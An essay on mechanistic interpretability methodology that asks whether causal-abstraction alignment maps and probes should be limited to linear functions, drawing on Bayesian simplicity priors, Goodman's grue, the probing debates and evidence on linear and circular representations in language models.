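Bayesians can build a preference for simplicity into their prior probabilities. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler equations should have higher prior probabilities. Jeffreys later gave the formula 2⁻ᵏ for these probabilities, where k increases with the order and degree of the equation and the size of its coefficients. Karl Popper pointed out that giving simpler families of curves higher probabilities contradicts the axioms of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has the coefficient zero, so the true curve can't be more likely to be a line than a parabola.

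Alignment maps raise the same problem. If a class of non-linear maps includes all the rotations, X can't be more likely to have an alignment among the rotations than in the whole class. The standard solution is to compare straight lines with parabolas whose squared term is not zero. For maps, this means comparing linear encodings with strictly non-linear ones. The team that gave layer 5 a 60% chance of holding X linearly and a 10% chance of holding it non-linearly had already done this, so its six-to-one prior in favour of linear encoding was coherent.

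Philosophers disagree about how far science needs priors that favor simplicity. Forster and Sober's use of Akaike's work suggested that scientists can often do without them, while Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defended the Bayesian side in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*. Even if the Bayesians are right and a preference for simple encodings is a reasonable starting point, that preference doesn't justify a rule that only linear maps are admissible.

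Under Bayes's rule, the odds on a hypothesis after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If we put the odds on a non-linear encoding at 1 to 999, and each of several independent experiments favours it by a factor of ten, the odds are about even after three experiments and about 1,000 to 1 after six. Enough evidence can therefore overcome a strong preference for linear encodings. But if we start with the odds on a non-linear encoding at zero, no amount of data can raise them.

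A team that searches only linear maps and concludes from a failed search that X is absent reasons as though non-linear encoding had probability zero. With the original prior, a failed search raised the probability of absence to 65%. If the team instead redistributes the 10% for non-linear encoding proportionally between the other two possibilities, the same failure raises it to 83%. The increase from 65% to 83% comes entirely from ruling out non-linear encoding in advance. Because no data can raise a probability of zero, this assumption is not a prior in the ordinary sense of an opinion held until the data change it.

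The restriction to linear maps can be defended as an order of search that does not assign non-linear maps a probability of zero. Researchers try linear maps first because they take less compute and because a linear success would be more informative, and they try non-linear maps if the linear ones fail. This is the best reply, and most of what it recommends seems right. It requires no claim about where networks encode variables, and it leaves the linear representation hypothesis open to refutation.

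But trying simpler maps first supports fewer conclusions than allowing only linear maps. A team that searches in this order can't report X as absent after a failed linear search, and it also needs to know when to stop. Large RevNets can align algorithms even with networks that have random weights, so a team that keeps moving to more complicated maps may always end with a success. A late success must therefore count for less than an early one, and the team has to decide how much less. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to decide this. Whatever rule a researcher chooses then serves the purpose that the restriction to linear maps was supposed to serve.

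### Whether linear maps are the simplest

Sutter and colleagues describe the identity map as the simplest of the three kinds of alignment map they use. It has no adjustable parameters, and it also prevents triviality. If a class of maps is adequate as long as an algorithm can fail the test under it, the argument from simplicity implies that researchers should use the identity map and go back to looking for variables in groups of neurons.

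Defenders of linear maps have good reason to reject the identity map, because it misses variables that training has spread over overlapping groups of neurons. But this reason is a finding about networks, and if it can rule out the identity map for being too narrow, a similar finding could rule out linear maps. The choice of linear maps therefore depends on the evidence.

There are also classes of map between the identity map and the rotations. A map could rotate neurons only in pairs, or mix no more than four at a time. The general invertible matrices are a broader class than the rotations, with 256 adjustable numbers for sixteen neurons compared with 120. All of these maps are linear. A researcher who wanted the simplest class that had worked so far would have to try the narrower ones first, and would probably settle on a different class for each network. That would be a reasonable policy,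 but it differs from simply requiring the map to be linear.

The map may not be the right thing to keep simple. An alignment is a claim about a map and an algorithm together, and one can often be simpler if the other is more complicated. Sober describes a similar difficulty in the debate over whether chimpanzees can tell what others see. A single hypothesis about mind reading explains many experiments, while its rivals explain each experiment separately by simpler processes, so both sides can claim to be more parsimonious.

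Suppose that each of the four objects is a single bit, and take the circuit that stores the left equality and the final answer. We can describe this circuit without a map by writing out a table for each of its functions. The left equality needs 4 rows, the answer needs 16 because it depends on all four bits, and the copied output needs 2, which makes 22 rows. We can also describe the circuit as the three-comparison algorithm together with a non-linear map. The algorithm needs three tables of 4 rows and the map needs another 4, so this description is shorter, at 16 rows. Someone who prefers the first description may object that the answer's 16-row table is three comparisons nested inside each other, and takes one line to write if we have a symbol for "same". This objection is fair, and it also means that the simplicity of a description depends on the language we write it in.

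### Grue and the choice of coordinates

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these claims cannot both be true of emeralds that nobody examines before *t*.

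Counting the clauses in definitions won't tell us whether to start from "green" or "grue", because the definitions are symmetrical. "Green" seems simpler to us because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But suppose "bleen" describes things that are examined before *t* and are blue, or are not examined before *t* and are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise. For that person, the definition of "green" mentions a time.

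"Linear" has the same weakness. A function that is linear in one set of coordinates stays linear if we rotate the coordinates, but generally not if we change them nonlinearly. If a RevNet aligns X with layer 5, we can use the RevNet's outputs as coordinates. In these coordinates, X lies in a flat subspace, and most subspaces of the original activations look curved. The claim that linear maps are simplest therefore depends on a prior choice of coordinates.

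The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that information theory offers a partial answer. Under certain measures of simplicity, the choice of language matters less as the amount of data grows, roughly because a translation manual between two languages has a fixed length. This helps when we compare descriptions much longer than the manual. It helps much less with alignment maps, because an alignment map is itself a translation manual between two sets of coordinates, so the difference we would be ignoring is about as large as the thing we are trying to measure.

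### The re-encoded circuit

The circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe is small enough to work out exactly how much depends on the coordinates. It stores two bits. D₁ is 1 if the left pair is the same, and D₂ is 1 if the answer is yes. The right equality, B₂, is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal (the XNOR function). If the inputs are random bits, the four possible states of D₁ and D₂ are equally likely.

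| D₁ (left pair same) | D₂ (answer) | B₂ (right pair same) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

An interchange intervention on B₂ should combine the base's left equality with the source's right equality, so the output should be yes when the two match. If an experimenter implements this by swapping D₂, the circuit outputs the source's own answer, which is yes when the source's left and right equalities match. That answer is correct exactly when the base and source have the same left equality. The swap therefore succeeds for half of all pairs, no better than a swap that does nothing.

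Other linear maps can do better, but only up to a point. Suppose the circuit outputs yes when the stored answer is greater than ½. A linear swap adds to the base some linear function of the difference between source and base. The new stored answer is therefore a sum *p* + *q*, where *p* depends only on the base and *q* only on the source. Take one base whose left pair is the same, with the value *p*₁, and one whose left pair differs, with *p*₀. Likewise, take one source whose right pair is the same, with *q*₁, and one whose right pair differs, with *q*₀. If the swap is to be right for all four combinations, we need

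*p*₁ + *q*₁ > ½ and *p*₀ + *q*₀ > ½,

*p*₁ + *q*₀ ≤ ½ and *p*₀ + *q*₁ ≤ ½.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four numbers sum to more than 1. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same four numbers sum to at most 1. They can't both be true, so the swap must get at least one of the four combinations wrong. This is what it means for XNOR not to be linearly separable. The sixteen possible pairs of base and source divide into four such groups of four, so a linear swap is right for at most twelve of the sixteen, or 75%.

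One linear map reaches this limit. Its coordinates are D₁ and the sum D₁ + D₂, and the swap replaces the base's sum with the source's. The new stored answer is then the source's sum minus the base's D₁. If the source's right pair differs, its sum is 1, and the result is correct for every base. If the source's right pair is the same, its sum is either 0 or 2. The circuit always outputs no for 0 and yes for 2, and each output is correct for half of the bases. Overall, the swap is correct for 75% of base-source pairs. The errors arise because the states in which the right pair differs lie between the two states in which it is the same.

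This map's two coordinates aren't perpendicular, so it isn't a rotation. The rotations that DAS usually searches do worse, reaching at most 62.5% with the threshold at ½. One way to reach 62.5% is to swap along a direction 30 degrees from the D₂ axis. The new stored answer is then a quarter of the base's answer plus three quarters of the source's, shifted up or down by 0.43 if their left equalities differ. When the base and the source store the same answer, the shift is too small to change the output, and the output is right half the time. When they store different answers, it is right three quarters of the time. Each case covers half of all pairs, so the average is 62.5%.

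The non-linear map that converts D₂ into B₂ and back gives the correct result for every pair. For the same circuit and algorithm, an experimenter who allows only linear maps will report at most 75% for the right equality, while one who allows this map will report 100%.

The non-linear map is more complicated only under some choices of variables, so its complexity doesn't show that the linear experimenter is right. In terms of D₁ and D₂, an experimenter who sets the left equality by hand has to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the right pair. In terms of the two equalities, the same intervention fixes just one variable, and we have to define D₂ as their XNOR. "Same right pair" and "answer" are related much as "green" and "grue" are, so we can't determine which of them the circuit computes with by comparing the lengths of their definitions.

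The natural reply is that a network's activations are privileged coordinates. The next layer multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, so it can compute a linear combination directly but needs further steps to compute a nonlinear one. This is a serious reason to prefer linear maps, and a speaker of "grue" has no comparable reason to prefer that predicate. But it depends on how networks work, and it would favour linear maps whether or not they were simple.

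## The earlier dispute over linear probes

The idea that linear combinations are special because a network's next layer can compute them directly is older than alignment maps. Between 2019 and 2022, language model researchers argued about it in connection with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. For example, a probe might take a language model's activations for "love" in "greed can blind love" and predict that the word is a noun. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers may conclude that the activations encode parts of speech.

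Many early probes were linear. They multiplied the activations by a matrix and chose the label with the highest score. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio defended this choice in 2016 by arguing that a deep classifier ends in a linear layer, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable. Other researchers replied that this argument applies only to the final layer. They used multilayer probes, which have one or more hidden layers and can also detect properties that the network encodes non-linearly. But a large enough multilayer probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its success may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network encodes.

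### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for a way to tell these two explanations apart. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a probe should be able to predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

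They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and got these percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from its greater ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Probes with little capacity therefore tend to be more selective, whether or not they are linear. Linear probes did best because they were poor at memorising, so the argument for them from selectivity is a version of the overfitting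 argument for simplicity.

Linear probes were less accurate on a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a matrix, reached 89.0%. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but it also scored 93.0% on the control task. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every type of probe for selectivity, the best multilayer probe reached 92.8% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about syntax, and they allowed for multilayer probes in such cases.

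Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals. They suspected that the probe had detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. Critics of non-linear alignment maps similarly worry that the map computes the variable it was supposed to find.

### The information-theoretic objection

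Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view. They held that the purpose of probing is to measure how much information the activations R carry about a property T. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is our uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average log loss is an upper bound on it. Subtracting this loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the bound falls short by exactly the probe's own error.

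For English parts of speech, H(T) is 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT, a transformer language model, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's activations carry at least about 3.38 bits. If a weaker probe left 0.50 bits, the estimate would drop to 3.11, although BERT would not have changed. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, and limiting its complexity only makes the measurement worse.

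The trouble is that with perfect probes we already know the result. Let S be the sentence and let R = f(S) be the activations that the network computes from it. Nobody can gain information about T just by processing the data they already have, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

If the network gives different activations to different sentences, then *f* has an inverse, and we can compute the sentence from the activations as S = f⁻¹(R). The same principle then implies that

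I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).

Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so the activations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, however the network has rearranged it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call the search for syntax in such activations "nonsensical" under their definition. They defend the assumption that different sentences produce different activations by noting that there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. The triviality theorem, which Tiago Pimentel proved with Sutter and colleagues five years later, relies on the same contrast.

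This measure leaves out whether a linear probe can recover the information. If the four states of the circuit that stores the left equality and the answer are equally likely, we start with one bit of uncertainty about the right equality. The two stored values together remove all of it, because the right pair matches exactly when those values agree. The circuit therefore carries one bit about the right equality, just as it would if it had a neuron for it. But a linear probe can classify at most three of the four states correctly. If we train it to minimise log loss, it does best by ignoring the activations and giving each answer a probability of 50%, which recovers no information.

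Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. The ideal solution to one is a look-up table, so probes score higher on selectivity if they are bad at memorising, even though people rely on memory when they learn words. They added that the multilayer probe made fewer errors overall, so it was less likely to mislead researchers about what ELMo encodes. This reply seems to miss part of the worry, because a probe that combines features itself can be very accurate without revealing much about what the network does with them.

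Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments showed that information can be present without being accessible. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations can't carry less information than these vectors, because one can recover the word from the activations and look up its vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the recovery step from limited data, and they called on researchers to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

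Later work also questioned what a control task measures. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the activations, and recommends using such a control to choose probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting a language model predicted random tags with 74% accuracy. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is always due to the probe alone.

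### Charging for complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that neither a probe's accuracy nor its simplicity is enough by itself to evaluate a representation. If only simplicity matters, the best representation is one that gives every word its own coordinate and ignores context. A very weak probe can use little more than the identity of a word, and a dictionary of each word's usual tag is right 86% of the time in English. So they trained many probes of different complexity and kept those that no other probe beat on both accuracy and simplicity. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, which researchers can compare across networks.

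The results depended on the task. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity. For full parsing in English, where the probe has to reconstruct the sentence's grammatical structure, the area under the curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Linear probes occupy one part of such a curve and have no special status. Pimentel and colleagues take the empirical reading of linearity, treating the idea that information lies in a flat subspace as an assumption that may be false, and suggest testing it by comparing classes of probe. But drawing the curve requires choosing a measure of complexity, such as the rank of a matrix or the ability to memorise shuffled labels, and they describe that choice as "a very open problem".

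Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined accuracy and complexity into a single number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations xᵢ, but only Alice has the labels yᵢ. Alice wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible, so she sends Bob a probe and then corrects its mistakes. The total cost is

L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where L(probe) is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the sum covers all the labels. A probe that memorises can have a small second term, but it costs a lot to send. In an alternative called the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small batch of labels, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next batch. A regularity that the probe can learn from few examples then gives a short code.

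Both codes separated real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't take context into account, a multilayer probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. By accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode the random tags better, but the real tags took 163 kilobits to send and the random tags took 267. In ELMo's first contextual layer, the gap widened to 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them, while description length gave the right one in all ten.

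Description length turns the preference for simplicity into a prior, since a probe with a higher prior probability has a shorter description. It doesn't require linearity, and Voita and Titov's main probe had two hidden layers. But *Pareto Probing* objected that one can always "hack" the prior to give a favoured probe a short description. Selectivity and description length can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first (31.4 against 26.0), which led Hewitt and Liang to ask whether the second layer represents parts of speech better, but Voita and Titov got the shortest code from the first layer.

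### Matching the probe to the network

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) made the proposal closest to Alain and Bengio's original argument. They asked how much information a given component of a network could extract from its input, and concluded that the probe should have exactly the same form as that component. Their measure is like mutual information, except that it uses the best predictor the component could compute instead of the best predictor of any kind. In the circuit that stores the left equality and the answer, a linear component can extract no information about the right equality, while a component with a suitable hidden layer can extract the whole bit.

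They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Each head multiplies the activations of two words by two learned matrices and compares the results. They trained a new head of this form to predict the syntax tree of a sentence. They estimated that English trees contain 31.2 bits on average, and the new head extracted up to 28.0 of these from BERT. When they forced the two matrices to be equal, a restriction modelled on earlier probes, the head extracted only 23. A probe that is too restricted can thus badly underestimate the information available to a network.

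On this account, whether a probe should be linear depends on the component that reads the activations. A linear probe is right for activations read by a linear final layer, but may be wrong elsewhere. This fits the view that a network's own activations are privileged coordinates. However, it also means that the linear restriction applies only relative to a particular component, since one layer may feed several components of different kinds.

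But a component may be able to extract information that it never uses. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of the attention heads BERT had learned produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. They acknowledged that their method gives only an upper limit on how much information a model uses, and that they would rather know the actual amount.

The two sides were measuring different things, so no further probing experiment could have settled the dispute. A researcher needs a powerful probe to find out what the activations contain and a linear probe to find out what a linear layer could read, so both sides can be right about the same network. Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that activations "genuinely" encode a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct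 Answers* (2026) uses a more specific control. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels. A control like this rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test.

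### From probes to interventions

Interchange interventions provide some of what the probing researchers lacked, because they can show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Suppose a layer has a neuron that records the right equality, but no later layer reads it. A probe on that neuron will score 100%, but swapping the neuron's value won't change the network's output, so IIA will be the same as if no swap had been made.

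This advantage shrinks as the alignment map becomes more flexible. Unlike a probe, an alignment map writes activations as well as reading them, so it can perform part of the network's computation, as the non-linear map did for the circuit that stores the left equality and the answer. As with probes, the researcher must decide how much the map may compute, and interventions alone don't settle this.

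Even linear maps can have too much freedom. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested seven ways of finding a single direction in the activations of Pythia, a family of language models. In one of their 29 tasks, the base begins "The author near the senators" and the source begins "The authors near the senators". Replacing the base's component along the right direction with the source's should change the model's next word from "is" to "are". They scored each method by how far this swap shifted the log odds between the two words. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, directions from DAS scored 9.95 on average and directions from linear probes scored 3.42. This gap is unsurprising, because DAS trains its direction to change the output, while a probe's direction is trained only to read information from the activations.

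However, Arora and colleagues also found that DAS could make the models produce arbitrary input–output mappings. They measured this with adapted control tasks and adjusted the scores for it. In the largest model, DAS then had a selectivity of 2.48, compared with 3.79 for linear probes. DAS remained ahead only in the three smallest of the nine models. Every method in the comparison used a single linear direction, and DAS could still impose behaviour on the model, so researchers who use linear maps still need controls.

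The networks with random weights that Sutter and colleagues tested can serve as another control. We could define a map's selectivity as its IIA on a trained network minus its IIA on an untrained copy. On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, their eight-layer RevNet would then have a selectivity near zero, because it succeeded almost perfectly on both. The map's complexity is more informative, because Sutter and colleagues report that the map needed for perfect IIA becomes less complex as the language model trains. A Pareto curve of IIA against complexity could therefore distinguish trained models from untrained ones even where the largest maps succeed on both, though it would not set a limit on how complex an acceptable map can be.

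A description-length penalty would supply such a point. Researchers would add the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its failed interventions, then choose the alignment with the lowest total. The online version would heavily penalise the RevNet that memorised 1,000 training examples, because such a map predicts new interventions poorly. It would be less effective against maps that succeed on held-out data in random networks, because their penalty would come only from the examples they needed to learn from. Researchers would also still have to choose a prior or a learning procedure, which would determine the size of the penalty.

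The architectural bottleneck principle would instead limit the map to functions that the network can compute on the layer's activations. If the next matrix multiplication must be able to read the variable, the map must be linear. But the effect of an intervention passes through all the remaining layers, which together can compute non-linear functions. If two later layers compare the left equality with the answer and use the result, the network uses the right equality without holding it in a linear subspace of the earlier layer. A rule based on the next multiplication would miss this, while a rule based on all the remaining layers might allow very complicated maps. To choose between these rules, we need to know how networks read their activations.

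## The empirical reading and its evidence

The linear representation hypothesis is an empirical conjecture about how trained networks read their activations. The weak version holds that networks linearly encode some variables, the middle version that they linearly encode most of the variables that matter for their behaviour, and the strong version that they linearly encode all of them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) takes the weak and strong versions from Smith (2024) and accepts that there is ample evidence for the weak one.

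These versions support different conclusions when a search fails to find X in layer 5. If networks encode all variables linearly, X is absent; if they encode most of them linearly, X is probably absent; if they encode only some linearly, we learn little. A researcher who justifies the linear restriction by facts about networks therefore needs at least the middle version. That version is the hardest to state, because "most" is vague without a list of the variables a language model uses, and nobody has one. It also matters which networks the claim covers, since an unusual encoding in a small network trained on a toy task may tell us nothing about language models.

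### Directions and subspaces

The word "linear" is ambiguous too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings researchers have given it. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept and nothing else.

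For concepts with two values, Park and colleagues proved that these meanings are connected. At its last layer, a language model turns the text *x* into a vector λ(x), and it also has a vector γ(y) for every word *y*. The probability that *y* comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Suppose that the step from a male word to its female counterpart always lies along one direction *g*, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg for some positive number α. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are then

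λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = αλ · g.

This is a linear function of the activations, so a linear probe can measure the concept. To change it, we add a vector whose dot product with *g* is positive and whose dot product with the directions of other concepts, such as English or French, is zero. Linear alignment maps also require that we can change one variable without disturbing the others, but they require this at any layer and for variables with any number of values.

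In the same formula, if we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, all the products λ · γ stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish the old vectors from the new ones. Perpendicular directions may no longer be perpendicular after we apply A, so the rotations DAS usually searches aren't privileged here. But flat subspaces stay flat. The way the network uses its last-layer activations therefore gives us a reason to count one set of subspaces as flat, which we lacked when we compared "green" with "grue". The argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because their activations feed non-linear components.

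Early statements of the hypothesis added that every feature is one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out to refute that part in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A two-dimensional feature counts against it only if the feature isn't just a combination of two one-dimensional ones. They called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and a set of dog breeds with one direction each would never be active together. A circle of points can't be split in either way, so it is irreducible.

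To find such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and looked at the activations each group could reconstruct. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles.

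The paper first circulated as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Its longer title followed a debate about what the circles refute, and the paper now explains in a footnote that the circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Chris Olah (2024), who helped to popularise the hypothesis, argued that the claim about directions matters more than the claim about one dimension, and Csordás and colleagues follow him.

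Causal abstraction allows a variable to be aligned with more than one dimension. Suppose that a layer stores the seven days at equal steps around a circle in a plane, and that the alignment map assigns both coordinates of the plane to the variable "day". A swap replaces the base's point with the source's point, so the result always represents a day. The day is a non-linear function of the two coordinates, but a linear map is enough because it only has to identify the plane. A single direction would not be enough. With Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate can't distinguish them. A slanted axis can give all seven days different coordinates, but a swap along it leaves the perpendicular coordinate at its base value, so the resulting point is usually off the circle.

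Allowing more dimensions makes the hypothesis harder to refute and could easily make it empty. Any seven points fit into a flat space of six dimensions, and any twelve into one of eleven, so it is no discovery that the months lie in some small subspace. The hypothesis can still fail if a variable is not encoded independently of the others, because the swap has to work whatever else the layer is storing. The right equality fails this test in the circuit that holds the left equality and the answer, because to change it we must sometimes raise the stored answer and sometimes lower it, depending on the left equality. A real counterexample to the subspace version would be a variable like this, whose encoding depends on the values of other variables.

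### What linear interventions have found

Geiger, Harding and Icard list research that uses linear maps on tasks ranging from arithmetic and syntax to game playing and entity binding (keeping track of which property belongs to which thing). Because these tasks have little in common, successes across them are better evidence than the same number of successes on one task. They easily establish the weak version, but they support the middle version less firmly, because researchers chose the tasks and used tools that can find only linear encodings.

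Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) present one of the most detailed recent cases in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and some ordinary sums. They used DAS to look for the starting point, the offset and the answer in the activations at the last word of the prompt. For example, if we put the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December.

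In a model with 4,096 dimensions per layer, subspaces of at most 16 dimensions isolated the starting month, weekday or hour and its offset with an IIA above 95% just before the MLP of layer 18, the block of neurons that follows that layer's attention heads. Just after the MLP, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and a subspace for the answer appeared with an IIA of up to 100%. The fall is as informative as the success, because a search free enough to align anything would still have found the starting month.

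Feucht and colleagues next used the subspaces that DAS had found separately for each task to copy activations from one task to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month if we count past December. Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for the three kinds of cyclic question, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without any intervention. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14 or 114. Such transfers gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases. The model apparently turns August into 8, adds 6, and converts the total back into a month. Nobody had trained the subspaces to work across tasks, so these results are hard to explain as an accident of the search.

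### Why training might produce linear encodings

A reason to expect linear encodings would let researchers extend the bet to untested variables, and several theories offer one. Engels and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues (2024) give theoretical support for the hypothesis that encodings are linear, assuming that hidden binary variables generate language. Later work starts from the statistics of text.

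Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. An embedding model learns the main patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

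log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than expected by chance. Each principal component of the learned vectors is an eigenvector of this table. Korchinski and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the table reflects several discrete attributes that are only weakly correlated, such as male/female and royal/common, then adding and subtracting word vectors solves analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen".

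Months don't fit that account, because the time of year is continuous and returns to its start. Karkada and colleagues assume instead that how strongly two months associate depends only on the interval between them, and they confirm that this describes real text well. The eigenvectors are then sine and cosine waves. Let *x* be a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, and let σ measure how slowly the association fades with distance. Up to a constant, the month's vector is

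[a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …],

where, when the points are many,

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones bend it out of its plane. If σ is 1, the second pair of coordinates is about half as large as the first pair, and the third pair is about a third as large as the first. Years of history don't repeat in a cycle, so they give an open curve with similar ripples. These shapes match those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

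The circle also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding "May") in order around it. Other words provide the missing information because the season affects a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August.

The same theory explains why linear probes can recover a date or a latitude from a curved code. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the fit. With the first *r* coordinates, the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks roughly as

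r^(−1/D),

where D is 1 for time and 2 for places on a map. To halve the error, we need about twice as many coordinates for a year and four times as many for a location.

This is a good reason to expect that models store the months, or places on a map, in a few leading dimensions that linear probes can read, but a weaker reason to expect the same of variables like the left equality, which no word names and which the network has to compute. The theorems concern models with one fixed vector per word, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that language models adapt their vectors to context in ways the theory doesn't cover. Karkada and colleagues also derive the arrangement of the vectors without examining which parts of it later layers use. The theory therefore makes the middle version more plausible for concepts that text expresses directly, but researchers mostly use alignment maps to study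 the intermediate steps of a computation.

### Circles and helices in computation

Engels and colleagues reported intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use the circles they had found to work out answers about weekdays and months. Feucht and colleagues reached a different conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt, where the model does the addition, no circle for the answer appears until layers 22 to 25, after the answer itself has emerged at layer 18.

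At layer 18, they found a set of smaller cycles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which the model also uses for ordinary sums. A number's position on the cycle of period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the cycle of period 2 shows whether it is even. The sums are written to these cycles by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Steering the model along the cycles changed its answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the experimenters had to multiply the size of the cycles by ten. They suspect that these features alone don't fully override the rest of the computation. The circles that are easy to see in a network are therefore not always the ones it uses to compute.

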